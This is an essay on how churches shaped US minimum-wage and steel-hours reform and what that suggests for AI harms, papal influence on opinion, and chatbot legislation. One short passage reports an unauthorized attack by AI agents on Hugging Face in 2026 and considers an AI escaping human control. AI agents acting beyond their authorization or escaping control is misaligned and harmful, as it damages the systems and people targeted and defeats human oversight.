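Frank Stettler, who made paper boxes in Portland, sued the commission along with one of his employees, Elmira Simpson. They argued that the law violated her freedom of contract, the right to accept whatever wage she chose. The law survived in *Stettler v. O'Hara* (1917) only because the U.S. Supreme Court divided equally. Louis Brandeis took no part because he had worked on Oregon's side of the case before joining the court. Although the case bore O'Hara's name, Felix Frankfurter, a lawyer for the Consumers' League, argued it on the grounds of women's health.

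Meanwhile, Ryan had written his most famous text. In December 1918 a committee of the bishops' wartime council urgently needed a plan for the postwar economy, and its secretary turned to Ryan. He dictated the plan two days after agreeing to write it, and the four bishops in charge approved it, according to *The Bishop's Program of Social Reconstruction*. It asked for a living wage, public housing, a right to organize, a share for workers in management, and insurance against sickness, unemployment and old age. The council released it on Lincoln's birthday in 1919. People came to treat it as the view of the whole American church, although the Catholic University of America notes that some prelates and business groups disputed that. By the mid-1920s many Catholics had repudiated it.

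Twenty years later Edward Mooney, the archbishop of Detroit, counted eleven main proposals in the program and observed that all but one had wholly or partly become law. This doesn't show that the bishops caused the laws, because Ryan's text summarized other plans then in circulation, including one in which the California State Federation of Labor had already demanded a legal minimum wage.

In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down the minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., by five votes to three. Justice George Sutherland's majority opinion relied on freedom of contract, which was close to the view of wages that Leo XIII had rejected in 1891. Catholic teaching could not reverse the decision. *Health and Safety vs. Freedom of Contract* (Fishback, 2022) attributes the change that followed to new justices and to the Depression, which made very low wages look like a danger to health. Starting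 in 1933, seven states passed new minimum wage laws for women, several of them based on a model bill from the Consumers' League. The court struck down New York's law in 1936 by a single vote. In 1937 Justice Owen Roberts changed sides, and the court upheld Washington State's 1913 law.

Three of the dissenting justices in 1936 wrote that a wage may be "forced upon employees by their economic necessities", which is very nearly Leo XIII's argument. The similarity doesn't show that Ryan influenced them. They said that society had learned this over the previous decade, and anyone who had seen the breadlines could have reached the same conclusion.

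The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set the first lasting national minimum wage, at 25 cents an hour. Frances Perkins, the secretary of labor, wrote the original bill. She was a devout Episcopalian, but she was acting for President Franklin Roosevelt, not her church. *The Rise of American Minimum Wages, 1912-1968* (Fishback and Seltzer, 2020) describes the fight over the bill as mainly one between regions. Shoe and textile makers in New England already paid more than the minimum and wanted to stop cheaper competition from the South. Southern Democrats held up the bill for months, until candidates who supported it won primaries in Florida and Alabama. Union leaders also objected to part of the bill, because they considered wage bargaining their job.

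Fishback and Seltzer give churches no role in their account, though economic historians may overlook sermons. Ryan had access to the people in power. He prayed at Roosevelt's second inauguration, and more than six hundred officials and judges came to his seventieth birthday dinner in 1939. But nobody has identified a vote in Congress that he changed. The president, the labor secretary and northern industry supported the bill, and it would very likely have passed without him. Ryan's influence is easier to find in the state laws of the 1910s. He probably also made it harder for Catholics, an important part of Roosevelt's coalition, to dismiss the minimum wage as socialism.

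### Excluded workers and religious opponents

The 1938 act covered only about half of private-sector employees. It excluded farm laborers, domestic servants, shop workers and government employees, groups that included most Black workers in the South. Farm laborers were not covered until 1966, and then at a lower rate. The state laws had similar gaps. Nearly all applied only to women and minors, and many exempted farms and private homes. Pennsylvania's 1937 law also exempted religious and charitable organizations.

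Although Congress adopted the phrase "living wage," the law also gave workers less than Ryan had asked for. He wanted every man to earn enough to support a wife and children. The national minimum wage has usually kept one person out of poverty, but Fishback and Seltzer calculate that a full-time worker earning it has never been able to keep a family of four above the poverty line.

Some religious leaders fought labor legislation. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let it regulate the work of anyone under 18. Ryan supported it. William O'Connell, the cardinal archbishop of Boston, thought it would give the government authority that belonged to parents, and he had his priests campaign against it. Massachusetts voters rejected the amendment by nearly three to one that November, and too few states ever ratified it. Manufacturers and farmers also campaigned against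 it, so the defeat can't be credited to O'Connell alone. Still, he reached Catholic voters shortly before they voted, which is more direct evidence of religious influence than anything in the history of the 1938 act.

### The Social Gospel and the rabbis

Protestants came to the steel campaign through the Social Gospel, whose preachers taught that Christians should establish God's kingdom on earth by reforming society as well as saving souls. Its best-known writer, Walter Rauschenbusch, had spent eleven years as a Baptist pastor on the edge of Hell's Kitchen, a poor district of New York. He wrote in 1912 that unions asking for a minimum wage and a shorter day stood for "human life against profits".

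In December 1908, the Federal Council of Churches (1908), a new association of the large Protestant denominations outside the Southern Baptist Convention, adopted the movement's main official text, the Social Creed. The Creed called for the abolition of child labor, protection from dangerous machinery and a living wage in every industry. It also asked for a gradual reduction of working hours to "the lowest practicable point". The Council, like Leo XIII, gave no number, so an employer could support the Creed while considering twelve hours the lowest practicable point.

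Jewish law requires employers to pay a poor laborer before sunset, a rule that comes from the Bible. The Talmud allows townspeople to set workers' wages and enforce them, which comes close to a legal minimum wage. In 1918 the Central Conference of American Rabbis, the association of Reform rabbis, adopted a labor platform that included a minimum wage, an eight-hour day and a weekly day of rest. This took some courage, because many Reform congregations had factory owners among their members.

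Jews probably influenced labor law more through the garment unions, whose leaders were mostly secular socialists, than through their rabbis. After the Triangle factory fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers in New York, many of them young Jewish women, Rabbi Stephen Wise spoke at a mass meeting to demand safer factories. The state passed dozens of safety laws over the next few years. The fire and the unions had aroused public anger, and Wise helped direct it at the owners and the state.

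### The twelve-hour day in steel

Steel furnaces run day and night, and many American mills staffed them with two twelve-hour shifts. Kelley credits the Pittsburgh Survey, begun in 1907, with exposing the long hours and low pay. The survey was a secular study, not the work of churches, and federal investigators soon confirmed its findings. In 1912 a committee at United States Steel, the largest producer, recommended shorter hours, but little changed.

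In September 1919, about 350,000 steelworkers went on strike for union recognition and an eight-hour day. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, refused to meet their leaders, and the strike collapsed in January. Clergy were on both sides. In Braddock, Pennsylvania, a Slovak priest named Adalbert Kazincy opened his church to strike meetings. The companies had influence over the press, the police and some church leaders, according to EBSCO's *Steelworkers Strike for Improved Working Conditions*.

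The Interchurch World Movement, a short-lived alliance of Protestant churches, sent a commission to investigate. Its report, published in 1920, found that about half the employees worked twelve-hour days, and that about half of those worked seven days a week. A secular research bureau in New York supplied much of the staff. Most of the facts were already known, but this time churches had sponsored the report. Gary had portrayed union organizers as revolutionaries, but it was much harder to portray a commission led by a Methodist bishop that way.

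After the strike, politicians took over the push to end the twelve-hour day. Gary said in 1921 that he expected to finish eliminating it within a year. In May 1922 President Warren Harding, urged on by his commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, invited the steel executives to dinner at the White House and asked them to end it. The industry appointed a committee, which rejected the change a year later. According to the Evening Post's *No Eight-Hour Day* (1923), the committee said that eight-hour shifts would raise prices by 15%, that there were too few workers to fill a third shift, and that the men didn't want the change. Gary accompanied the refusal with a speech on religion, in which he said that people who doubt the Bible are dangerous, according to the labor newspaper Radnik's *Gary on 12-Hour Day in the Steel Industry* (1923).

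In June the Federal Council of Churches, the Reform rabbis' conference and the National Catholic Welfare Council, where Ryan ran the department for social questions, replied with a joint statement. In the text, printed in *Demand End of Twelve Hour Day*, they called the twelve-hour day "morally indefensible", said that economic laws could not rank equally with the laws of justice, and told the industry that they expected a different report. Time's *How Long?* (1923) put their combined membership at over 50 million. That figure counts everyone on the rolls, most of whom had no say in the statement, and the rabbis' conference spoke for only one branch of Judaism.

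The industry gave way within weeks. In his *Letter to Judge E. H. Gary on Abolition of the Twelve-Hour Day*, dated 18 June (Harding, 1923), the president accepted that a sudden change would be harmful while labor was short, and asked for a promise to end the twelve-hour day once there was a surplus. Time reported in July that the directors had written back with that promise. U.S. Steel began moving to three shifts in August, without waiting long for the surplus.

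President Harding seems to have set the terms, since the directors' promise followed his wording almost exactly, while the churches had wanted an immediate end to the practice. He had also been pressing the industry for a year before the joint statement. But the executives refused him in May and agreed by early July, and the joint statement was one of the few things that happened in between. Harding told Gary that the public "conclusively" wanted the change. He didn't mention the churches, but they had just given him the best evidence for that claim. The churches probably brought the decision forward, perhaps by years, though they would have had much less effect under a president who didn't care.

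The workers had little to do with the final decision because their union had collapsed. They also lost income. U.S. Steel raised hourly pay by about a quarter for men who moved from twelve hours to eight, so they earned roughly ten hours' pay at the old rate, a sixth less than before. No law required the change, so only public opinion and the companies' word kept the twelve-hour day from coming back.

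### Job loss from AI

People who cite this history as a precedent for AI usually assume that workers' injuries were easy to see, that governments could act after the harm had begun, and that churches had strong unions as allies. Not all of these conditions apply equally to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Workers' losses from AI are only partly visible. Gleason could ask a laundry worker what she earned and compare the answer with the price of a room and meals. A clerk who loses her job can describe the loss just as clearly, but the cause is harder to establish, since her employer may blame AI for cuts he would have made anyway or attribute cuts that AI made possible to the economy. People a company never hired because of AI are even harder to find. A modern version of the Oregon survey would need payroll records and information about which tasks software had taken over, and companies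 have little reason to volunteer either. A religious body with schools, charities and parishes in every city could help collect workers' accounts.

Governments can still act after workers have lost their jobs, since money and training help even when they come late. But American reform has been slow. Congress set a national minimum wage 32 years after Ryan published his book, and the law still didn't cover house cleaners. Employers replaced hand labor with machines over decades, but if AI displaces office workers in five years, a reform that takes thirty will mostly help the next generation.

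The early campaigns also offer few remedies for displacement. The Social Creed did ask for protection from hardships caused by the "swift crisis of industrial change", which could also describe job loss from AI. But shorter shifts and minimum wages help people who have jobs. The closest remedy was unemployment insurance, which Congress established through the Social Security Act of 1935, during a depression that had put millions of voters out of work.

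Strong unions mattered less in these two cases than the comparison implies. Most women covered by the state wage laws had no union, and parts of the labor movement opposed the first law, according to EBSCO's *Massachusetts Adopts the First Minimum Wage Law in the United States*. In steel, the churches' campaign succeeded after the union's defeat. So low union membership today, about one American worker in ten, doesn't rule out a similar campaign. The greater difference is that steel companies still needed the workers they had defeated and had to worry about the next strike, whereas a company replacing its staff with software has less to fear from them each year.

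Business support may be the part of this history that applies best to AI. Fishback argues that many labor laws of the period passed only after some employers joined the reformers, usually to make competitors adopt practices those employers already followed. An insurer that keeps human claims handlers might likewise support a law requiring its competitors to keep them.

### Harms that cannot be reversed

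The precedent is much weaker for extinction or a permanent loss of control. The minimum wage advanced by trial and error. Massachusetts passed a law without real penalties, Oregon added them, the Supreme Court struck down one version after another, and states rewrote their bills until a majority of justices approved. The delays hurt many people, but the country could try again, which nobody could do after human extinction.

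A priest also could not survey the victims of extinction beforehand. O'Hara's strongest evidence was the gap between ten dollars and what women earned. Someone who asks a legislature to prevent extinction has only expert estimates and some alarming incidents. Those incidents could matter a great deal. States regulated boilers and mines because accidents had killed people, and the rules then prevented later accidents. The unauthorized attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed British parliamentarians in a similar way. But incidents can lead to rules in time only if small failures come first and people take them seriously, and an AI system capable of escaping human control might not fail in a minor way first.

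For such a harm, the Vatican's early rejection of human cloning is a closer precedent than either labor campaign. The steel case is still useful because the companies gave in quickly. Religious leaders made a specific demand of a few companies, a president made nearly the same one, and the companies agreed within two months of refusing, which is fast enough to help prevent a harm. A few companies also build the most advanced AI, and public criticism can reach their executives too.

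But Gary gave up very little. His mills kept making steel, his American competitors changed their shifts along with him, and he could have gone back to two shifts if the experiment had failed. A developer that agreed not to build superintelligence would give up the product it raised money to build, while rivals abroad might carry on. The promise would also have to last, because breaking it even once could produce a system that nobody can control, whereas a steel company that broke its word in 1930 would have made its men work longer hours only until someone stopped it.

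## Whether religious statements change public opinion

Scientific opinion polls did not begin until the 1930s, so in 1923 President Harding had no way to check his claim about what the public wanted from the steel industry. Researchers have since surveyed Americans before and after two major Catholic statements, the US bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear arms and Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Both statements probably changed some Catholics' views. Pollsters were surveying people about AI within days of Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas*, but nobody seems to have published a study showing whether it changed anyone's mind.

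### The bishops' letter on nuclear arms

In May 1983 the US bishops voted 238 to 9 for *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter, or teaching letter to their own people. They condemned the deliberate bombing of civilians, opposed any first use of nuclear weapons, and accepted deterrence only as a stage toward disarmament. They also wanted a halt to new nuclear weapons, while President Ronald Reagan was building more.

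The best evidence of the letter's effect comes from the General Social Survey, for which interviewers questioned a new sample of Americans most springs. Andrew Greeley, a sociologist and Catholic priest, used it in *American Catholics since the Council* (1985). Just before the letter, about a third of Catholics and a third of Protestants said the country spent too much on arms. A year later the Protestant share had hardly changed, but the Catholic share had risen by about 20 points to just over half, an unusually large shift in public opinion for one year.

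The comparison with Protestants rules out some other explanations, such as *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans, Protestants included, watched in November 1983. It can't rule out causes that affected Catholics more. Many Catholics lived in the Northeast, where the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals was strong, and the bishops were partly responding to that campaign. The survey also reached only a few hundred Catholics a year, and different ones each time, so chance may account for part of the change. But the survey may instead understate the effect, because the bishops had published drafts in 1982 and some Catholics may already have changed their minds by early 1983.

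Most Catholic voters chose Reagan in November 1984, so the change in Catholic opinion on military spending did not decide how they voted. A voter can think the Pentagon spends too much and still choose a president because of the economy.

### Before and after Laudato Si'

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'* on 18 June 2015. In it, he called action on climate change a moral duty and said that scientists broadly agreed about warming. *The Francis Effect* (2015), from George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication, is based on a survey of 905 adults, 222 of them Catholic according to Commonweal. Researchers there and at Yale questioned them in the spring and again in October, after Francis had visited the United States.

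Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reports that the share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose from 64% to 74%, while the share of all Americans rose from 62% to 66%. Since about a quarter of the panel was Catholic, the share among everyone else must have risen by only about two points. The share of Catholics who were certain of warming rose from 31% to 44%, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015).

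A panel is better than two separate samples because it re-interviews the same people, so differences between samples can't explain a change. But it can't separate the encyclical's effect from that of other events in those months, including the pope's visit and President Barack Obama's new limits on power plants. Quartz's headline credits "one speech" with the shift, which the survey could not show. A ten-point change among 222 Catholics is also only about 22 people.

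The panel members' own accounts of their views fit a weaker effect. About 35% of Catholics said Francis had influenced them, but most of these said only "a little". National Catholic Reporter reports that half of the people who reported an influence had grown more concerned and 8% less concerned. It also reports that only 4% of Catholics said their views had changed in the past year. People are poor at remembering what they used to think, so the 4% may be too low, but it is still hard to reconcile with a mass change of opinion.

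If the encyclical caused the change, Catholics who attend Mass every week should have moved most. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, tested this with about 890 people from the same panel. They measured support for more action on global warming by Congress, the president, companies and citizens, on a scale from 1 to 5. Weekly attendance was associated with a larger increase in support among Catholics than among other people. The difference was 0.27 points, too large to attribute easily to chance.

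That figure makes the effect look bigger than it was, because it compares the gap between frequent and infrequent churchgoers among Catholics with the same gap among everyone else. The differences in the paper's model were small. On a five-point scale, weekly Mass-goers moved about 0.2 points more than other Catholics, and only about 0.09 points more than non-Catholics who rarely attended church.

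Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also asked how Francis persuaded people. Churchgoing Catholics who became more certain that warming was happening also became more supportive of action, while those who came to see it as a religious issue did not. They conclude that Francis changed people's policy views by changing their beliefs about facts. However, the two changes happened together, and another event could have caused both. If they are right, *Magnifica Humanitas* may be poorly suited to changing policy views, because Leo argues much more about what AI means for human beings than about what it is likely to do.

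### Conservative Catholics and the pope's credibility

In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found no broad rise in concern about climate change after *Laudato Si'* came out. They used 2,755 telephone interviews, half from the week before the encyclical's release and half from the two weeks after. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more worried about climate change than liberals who hadn't, and conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives.

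Conservative Catholics were uncomfortable because their pope and their political allies disagreed about climate change. They mostly resolved this by deciding that Francis was not a credible guide on the issue. They were following the example of Republican politicians such as Jeb Bush, a Catholic presidential candidate who said he did not get economic policy from his pope.

In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, Li says the pope's call "backfired" with conservatives. The study's design doesn't quite support that word, because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. People who follow politics closely are more likely to hear such news and also more likely to hold their party's opinion, so the conservatives who had heard of it may already have been the most skeptical. The finding about credibility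 has the same weakness, although it fits what psychologists know about how people treat unwelcome messages. *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters*, an analysis of a separate panel of 602 adults, starts from the same idea, that people judge a message partly by whether their own group would accept it.

The Yale and Annenberg results conflict less than they appear to. Annenberg finished interviewing two weeks after the encyclical was published, when only 29% of respondents had heard of it. Yale's October survey came after months of coverage and a papal tour. An encyclical may do little by itself but much more when a popular pope repeats its message over a summer. Such effects can also fade. In June 2015, YouGov found that the encyclical had shifted some Catholics' views about as much as a government report on rising temperatures had in January, but the January shift soon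 disappeared.

The clearest effect on behavior was among people who already agreed with Francis. Myers, Roser‐Renouf and colleagues (2017) used the 2015 panel to study activism in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*. People who were worried about the climate and had heard a lot from the pope became more willing to join a campaign and more likely to reward companies that acted on warming. Among the less worried, hearing more from him made no difference. The result for contacting government officials, the kind of activism legislators notice most, was too weak to rely on. Myers and colleagues warn that people who reported hearing the pope often may simply tend to answer yes to survey questions.

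### Experiments with the pope's name

In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns who gets the message, so any later difference between the groups comes from the message or from chance. But experiments are less realistic. Everyone who gets the message pays attention to it for a few minutes, whereas most Catholics never open an encyclical, and researchers usually measure the effect on the same day.

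In an experiment with about 1,200 Americans, those who briefly saw a photograph of Pope Francis became more likely to call climate change a moral issue. Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* reports that the change was especially strong among Republicans. A person can accept that an issue is moral and still reject what the pope says about the science, so this result does not necessarily contradict the Annenberg finding. Because the experiment tested only brief exposure, it cannot show that the effect is "lasting," as the headline claims.

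In late 2015, the political scientist David Buckley gave a national sample of Catholic voters an environmental message attributed either to Pope Francis or to unnamed environmental leaders (*Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis*, 2020). The pope's name affected conservative and very religious Catholics in much the same way as other Catholics. But Catholics who already liked how Francis was leading the Church responded very differently from those who did not. So a pope can't count on his office to persuade Catholics who dislike him.

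A pope should have found it easier to change opinion on climate in Italy, where the issue is less partisan. In January 2022, Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash (2023, *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*) divided 1,200 Italians into three groups. All read a mock newspaper article with a moral argument about the climate damage from meat. The article attributed the argument to Pope Francis for one group, to a philosophy professor for another, and to no one for the third. The researchers then asked whether people would give €20 to a group campaigning for a meat tax.

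Attributing the argument to the pope made no difference, even among Catholics. Very religious people were more willing to give than others in all three groups, but slightly less so when the argument came from the pope. The test was hard because it combined a new tax, a donation and Italian food. It also measured only the effect of adding the pope's name, since the comparison group also read the moral argument. Francis's reasons may well have persuaded Italians even though his authority added nothing.

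### How few Catholics heard it in church

Most of this research assumes that Catholics received the message. According to a NORC poll that Li and colleagues cite, 40% of American Catholics had heard of *Laudato Si'* by July 2015, and 23% of those, or about one in eleven American Catholics overall, had heard about it at Mass. Far more heard the pope's views from the news media, which also carried the politicians' replies.

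U.S. Catholic bishops rarely mentioned climate change in their diocesan columns. Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke of Creighton University, a Jesuit school, read more than 12,000 columns that bishops published in official diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019. The columns came from 171 of the country's 178 dioceses, according to Newswise's *U.S. Bishops Silent on Moral Issue of Climate Change, New Study Finds*. Inside Climate News' *Catholic Bishops in the US Largely Ignore the Pope's Concern* reports that only 93 columns, fewer than one in a hundred, mentioned climate change, and only 56 of those described it as real.

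Religion News Service's *Study* (2021), an essay by the researchers, reports that only nine of the bishops' columns named a climate policy, such as the Paris Agreement. When bishops wrote about *Laudato Si'*, they mentioned abortion as often as climate change, although Francis had mentioned climate change 24 times and abortion once. The researchers suspect that the bishops' conservatism explains their silence on the climate. However, a bishop who never wrote about the climate may have encouraged his priests to preach on it.

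The small effects in the surveys are therefore not a fair test of what would happen if a pope, his bishops and their priests all pressed the same point. The 1983 letter came closer to that, since the bishops wrote it themselves, debated the drafts in public and approved it almost unanimously. That may be part of why Catholic opinion seems to have moved further on nuclear weapons than on climate change. On AI, the bishops' conferences have at least posted videos and study guides. Nobody has yet published a count of diocesan columns on *Magnifica Humanitas*, but the Creighton method would work just as well for that.

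### Polls on AI since the encyclical

Americans were uneasy about AI before Leo wrote his encyclical. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put the share at 65% in a poll that began four days after the encyclical came out, compared with 71% on a similar question in early May. There is no sign that Leo alarmed people. The fall doesn't mean that he reassured them either, because the wording differed and polls a few weeks apart often vary by several points.

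The YouGov poll comes closest to testing the encyclical's ideas. The pollsters asked people whether they agreed with five statements, lightly edited from real remarks, without saying who had made them.

| Statement | Source | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | Pope Leo XIV | 83% |
| AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot imagine today | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% |
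| People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationship and love | Pope Leo XIV | 61% |
| AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 22% |

*Poll*, Scanlon's (2026) report for the Catholic news service OSV News, describes these people as agreeing with Pope Leo. They agreed with his sentences without knowing he had written them, and most would probably have agreed a month earlier, so the survey can't show that he influenced them. It does show that his ideas already have wide support, and that people who dislike him agreed about as often as his admirers. Many people also seem to accept something close to the Vatican's distinction between performance and understanding. Only 43% said AI currently thinks and reasons worse than humans do, about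 half the share who agreed that AI doesn't know what love means.

The low figure for extinction needs careful interpretation because Yudkowsky's statement leaves no room for doubt. A person who put the chance of extinction at 10%, or even 40%, ought to disagree with it. Half of Americans disagreed, and the others who did not agree gave no clear answer. Leo's two statements are about what AI is and how people should treat it, so responses to them would not show whether readers of the encyclical had become more worried about jobs, weapons or human survival.

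There is little data on how religious people differ on AI. Pollsters routinely break down answers on AI by party and age, as YouGov did here, but much less often by denomination or church attendance. ACS Technologies' *What Catholics have told us about AI* draws on a March 2026 survey of 1,500 people, 21% of them Catholic. The company sells software to churches, and it asked about AI in church life, not AI policy. The sample of about 315 Catholics is also too small to compare weekly Mass-goers with the rest precisely. Better data may come from Brandon Vaidyanathan, a sociologist at Catholic University of America. The university reports that he has surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans through Gallup about beauty and belief, with several questions on AI.

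### Whether AI will divide Catholics as climate did

Leo had a large advantage over Francis because AI divided Republicans and Democrats less than climate change had. Most Republicans already rejected the accepted science of climate change when Francis published in 2015. In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly, so a conservative Catholic could agree with Leo about AI without disagreeing with most Republicans.

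That advantage may not last, because Leo has become more divisive. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports that 78% of Catholics had a good opinion of him in the week after the encyclical, down from 84% the previous summer. Detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026) show that unfavorable views among all adults rose from 8% to 18%. The encyclical is unlikely to be the cause, since Leo and President Trump had been quarreling for months over the war in Iran, and half of Catholics thought Trump had been too critical of the pope.

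Polling on the quarrel gives some idea of how Catholics choose between the pope and the president. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed more with Pope Leo about the war or with Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Catholics preferred Leo by 42% to 31%, while Republicans of all religions preferred Trump and Vance by 66% to 10%. The poll measures whose side people take, not whether Leo persuaded anyone. But if fewer than half of American Catholics side with the pope on a war, he can't expect much deference on AI.

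Trump's remark in September that fears about AI were a "hoax" could start the same process. If Republican politicians repeat it, conservative Catholics will again hear their party and their pope say opposite things. Buckley's and Li's results suggest that many would then keep the party's view and lower their opinion of Leo's judgment on AI. If the politicians stay divided, Catholics will have less reason to do so. A new poll that asked about Leo's credibility on AI, with separate results for Republican and Democratic Catholics, would show fairly early whether Republican Catholics were losing confidence in his judgment.

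### A study that would answer the question

A true before-and-after study of the encyclical would need people whose views on AI were recorded before 25 May. Pew probably has the best chance of doing one, because it surveys a standing panel and knows its members' religion. It could ask the same people the February questions again, ask what they had heard about the encyclical and where, and compare weekly Mass-goers with other Catholics and with Protestants. The comparison would be rough, because people in all these groups have since heard about Anthropic's warnings and the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Only a difference between the groups could suggest that the encyclical had an effect.

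An experiment could separate Leo's argument from his authority. Researchers would divide Catholics by lot into four groups. The first would read something unrelated to AI, the second a passage from the encyclical on work with no name attached, the third the same passage with Leo's name, and the fourth the same passage under the name of an economist. All of them would then answer separate questions about jobs, war and extinction, and answer them again a month later. A difference between the first two groups would come from the argument, and a difference between the second and third from the pope. (Whether a message about one risk lowers concern about another needs a different experiment, in which people read about competing risks.)

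To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, researchers would need roughly 1,600 Catholics in each of four groups, or 6,400 in all. Pew Research Center's June survey of 9,750 people included 1,848 Catholics. With that many split into four groups, researchers could detect a shift of about nine points, which is nearly as large as the one among Catholics in 2015 and much larger than most messages produce.

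Neither study would show how much priests can influence their parishioners' opinions, but a bishop could find out at little expense. A diocese with 200 parishes could randomly assign half of them to hear a homily on AI in Advent and the other half to hear it in Lent, then survey parishioners in January. No parish would miss the homily. The survey would measure the effect of ordinary preaching on ordinary churchgoers, including those who didn't pay attention.

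## Which AI harms religious groups have pressed on governments and companies

Religious groups can influence a law by lobbying the people who write it, without first changing what their own members think. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, they lobbied hardest to protect children from chatbots and to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. They mostly sent statements of principle about work, which takes up much of Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*. They seem to have taken almost no part in the fights over state laws on the most advanced AI systems.

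Religious groups' requests are easier to document than their influence. A senator who votes as the bishops wanted may have heard the same request from a governor and seen support for it in a poll. Good evidence of influence would be a lawmaker crediting a religious group, or a change in a bill that follows the group's advice, but there is very little of either. Most claims of religious influence come from the groups themselves or their allies.

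### Work

In June 2025, the chairmen of six committees of the US bishops' conference (USCCB) wrote to congressional leaders about AI. USCCB's *Positions on Artificial Intelligence* lists seven subjects in the letter: labor and the economy, family life, healthcare, education, civic life, warfare, and energy and the environment. The bishops' communications committee also supports legislation on AI ethics that would cover employment, among other things, but the summary doesn't name a bill.

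The encyclical didn't change this approach right away. A few weeks after it appeared, The Tablet, the Diocese of Brooklyn's newspaper, still treated the 2025 letter as an important guide to how the bishops would lobby on AI. It also reported that the conference's Committee on Doctrine would lead the work. A separate domestic justice committee deals with wages and unions.

The chairman of that committee, Archbishop Shelton Fabre of Louisville, took up AI in September in *Labor Day Statement 2026* (Fabre, 2026). He repeats Leo's warnings about surveillance, repetitive tasks and unemployment, and adds that young people have suffered most so far. He wants workers to have a part in how AI develops and to get retraining if they need it. He invites the government, unions and companies to share responsibility for protecting work, but he doesn't announce a joint campaign with a union or endorse a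 bill. The program that John Ryan wrote for the bishops in 1919 asked for unemployment insurance and public housing, which a legislator could turn into a bill, whereas Fabre leaves most of the policy for legislators to design.

Congress passed no new law on AI and jobs either, so no one could credit the bishops with one. In late September 2026, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs.

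### Children and companion chatbots

Religious groups were far more specific about companion chatbots, programs that act as a user's friend or romantic partner. In 2024 a teenager named Sewell Setzer killed himself after becoming obsessed with one. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) reports that the bioethicist Michael Baggot has advised Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia.

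The main bill on the subject is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose AI solicits sexual content from minors or produces it for them. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from his office, lists supporters as far apart politically as Mike Lee of Utah and Chris Murphy of Connecticut.

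The GUARD Act is also the best evidence of religious influence on an AI bill. Chow reports that the Faith Family Technology Network put together a working group that "shaped the final text". The network is a weekly meeting of religious leaders, policy writers, technologists and academics. The Institute for Family Studies, a research organization that promotes marriage and family life, sponsors it. But the article quotes the network's two leaders and no one from Hawley's staff, and doesn't specify which words the group changed. Comparing the group's suggestions with successive drafts of the bill would show what it changed, if either side published them.

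*Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, lists more than sixty endorsers, including the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Research Council, Concerned Women for America and several small ministries that work against sex trafficking. These organizations had campaigned against pornography and trafficking for years, and could treat sexualized chatbots as a new form of the same problem. No denomination or bishops' conference is on the list. It also includes prosecutors, a rape crisis organization and mental health charities, any of which could have persuaded a senator with secular arguments.

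Bereaved parents probably mattered more than any of these groups. Some had testified to the Senate about their children's deaths. In April 2026 they pressed Congress to choose the GUARD Act over a narrower bill that would give parents controls over how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). They thought such proposals put most of the burden on families. Some religious conservatives saw no conflict between the two approaches. Concerned Women for America endorsed the GUARD Act and is also listed as a supporter of the CHATBOT Act, a bill to give parents more tools, in statements published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

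The GUARD Act cleared a Senate committee in the spring, which the National Center on Sexual Exploitation celebrated in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*. At the end of April, two House members, one from each party, introduced a House version, according to Representative Blake Moore's office (2026). In June the House passed a broader package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. The package left out the duty of care, a legal obligation on companies to prevent harm to young users, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers had still not agreed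 when Congress left to campaign.

The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) joined a coalition that urged the House to restrain chatbots, and another that supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit AI images made of them without their consent. In explaining its support for the bill, the NAE cites the inherent worth of every person. This general idea of dignity led it to back a narrow measure that a court could apply.

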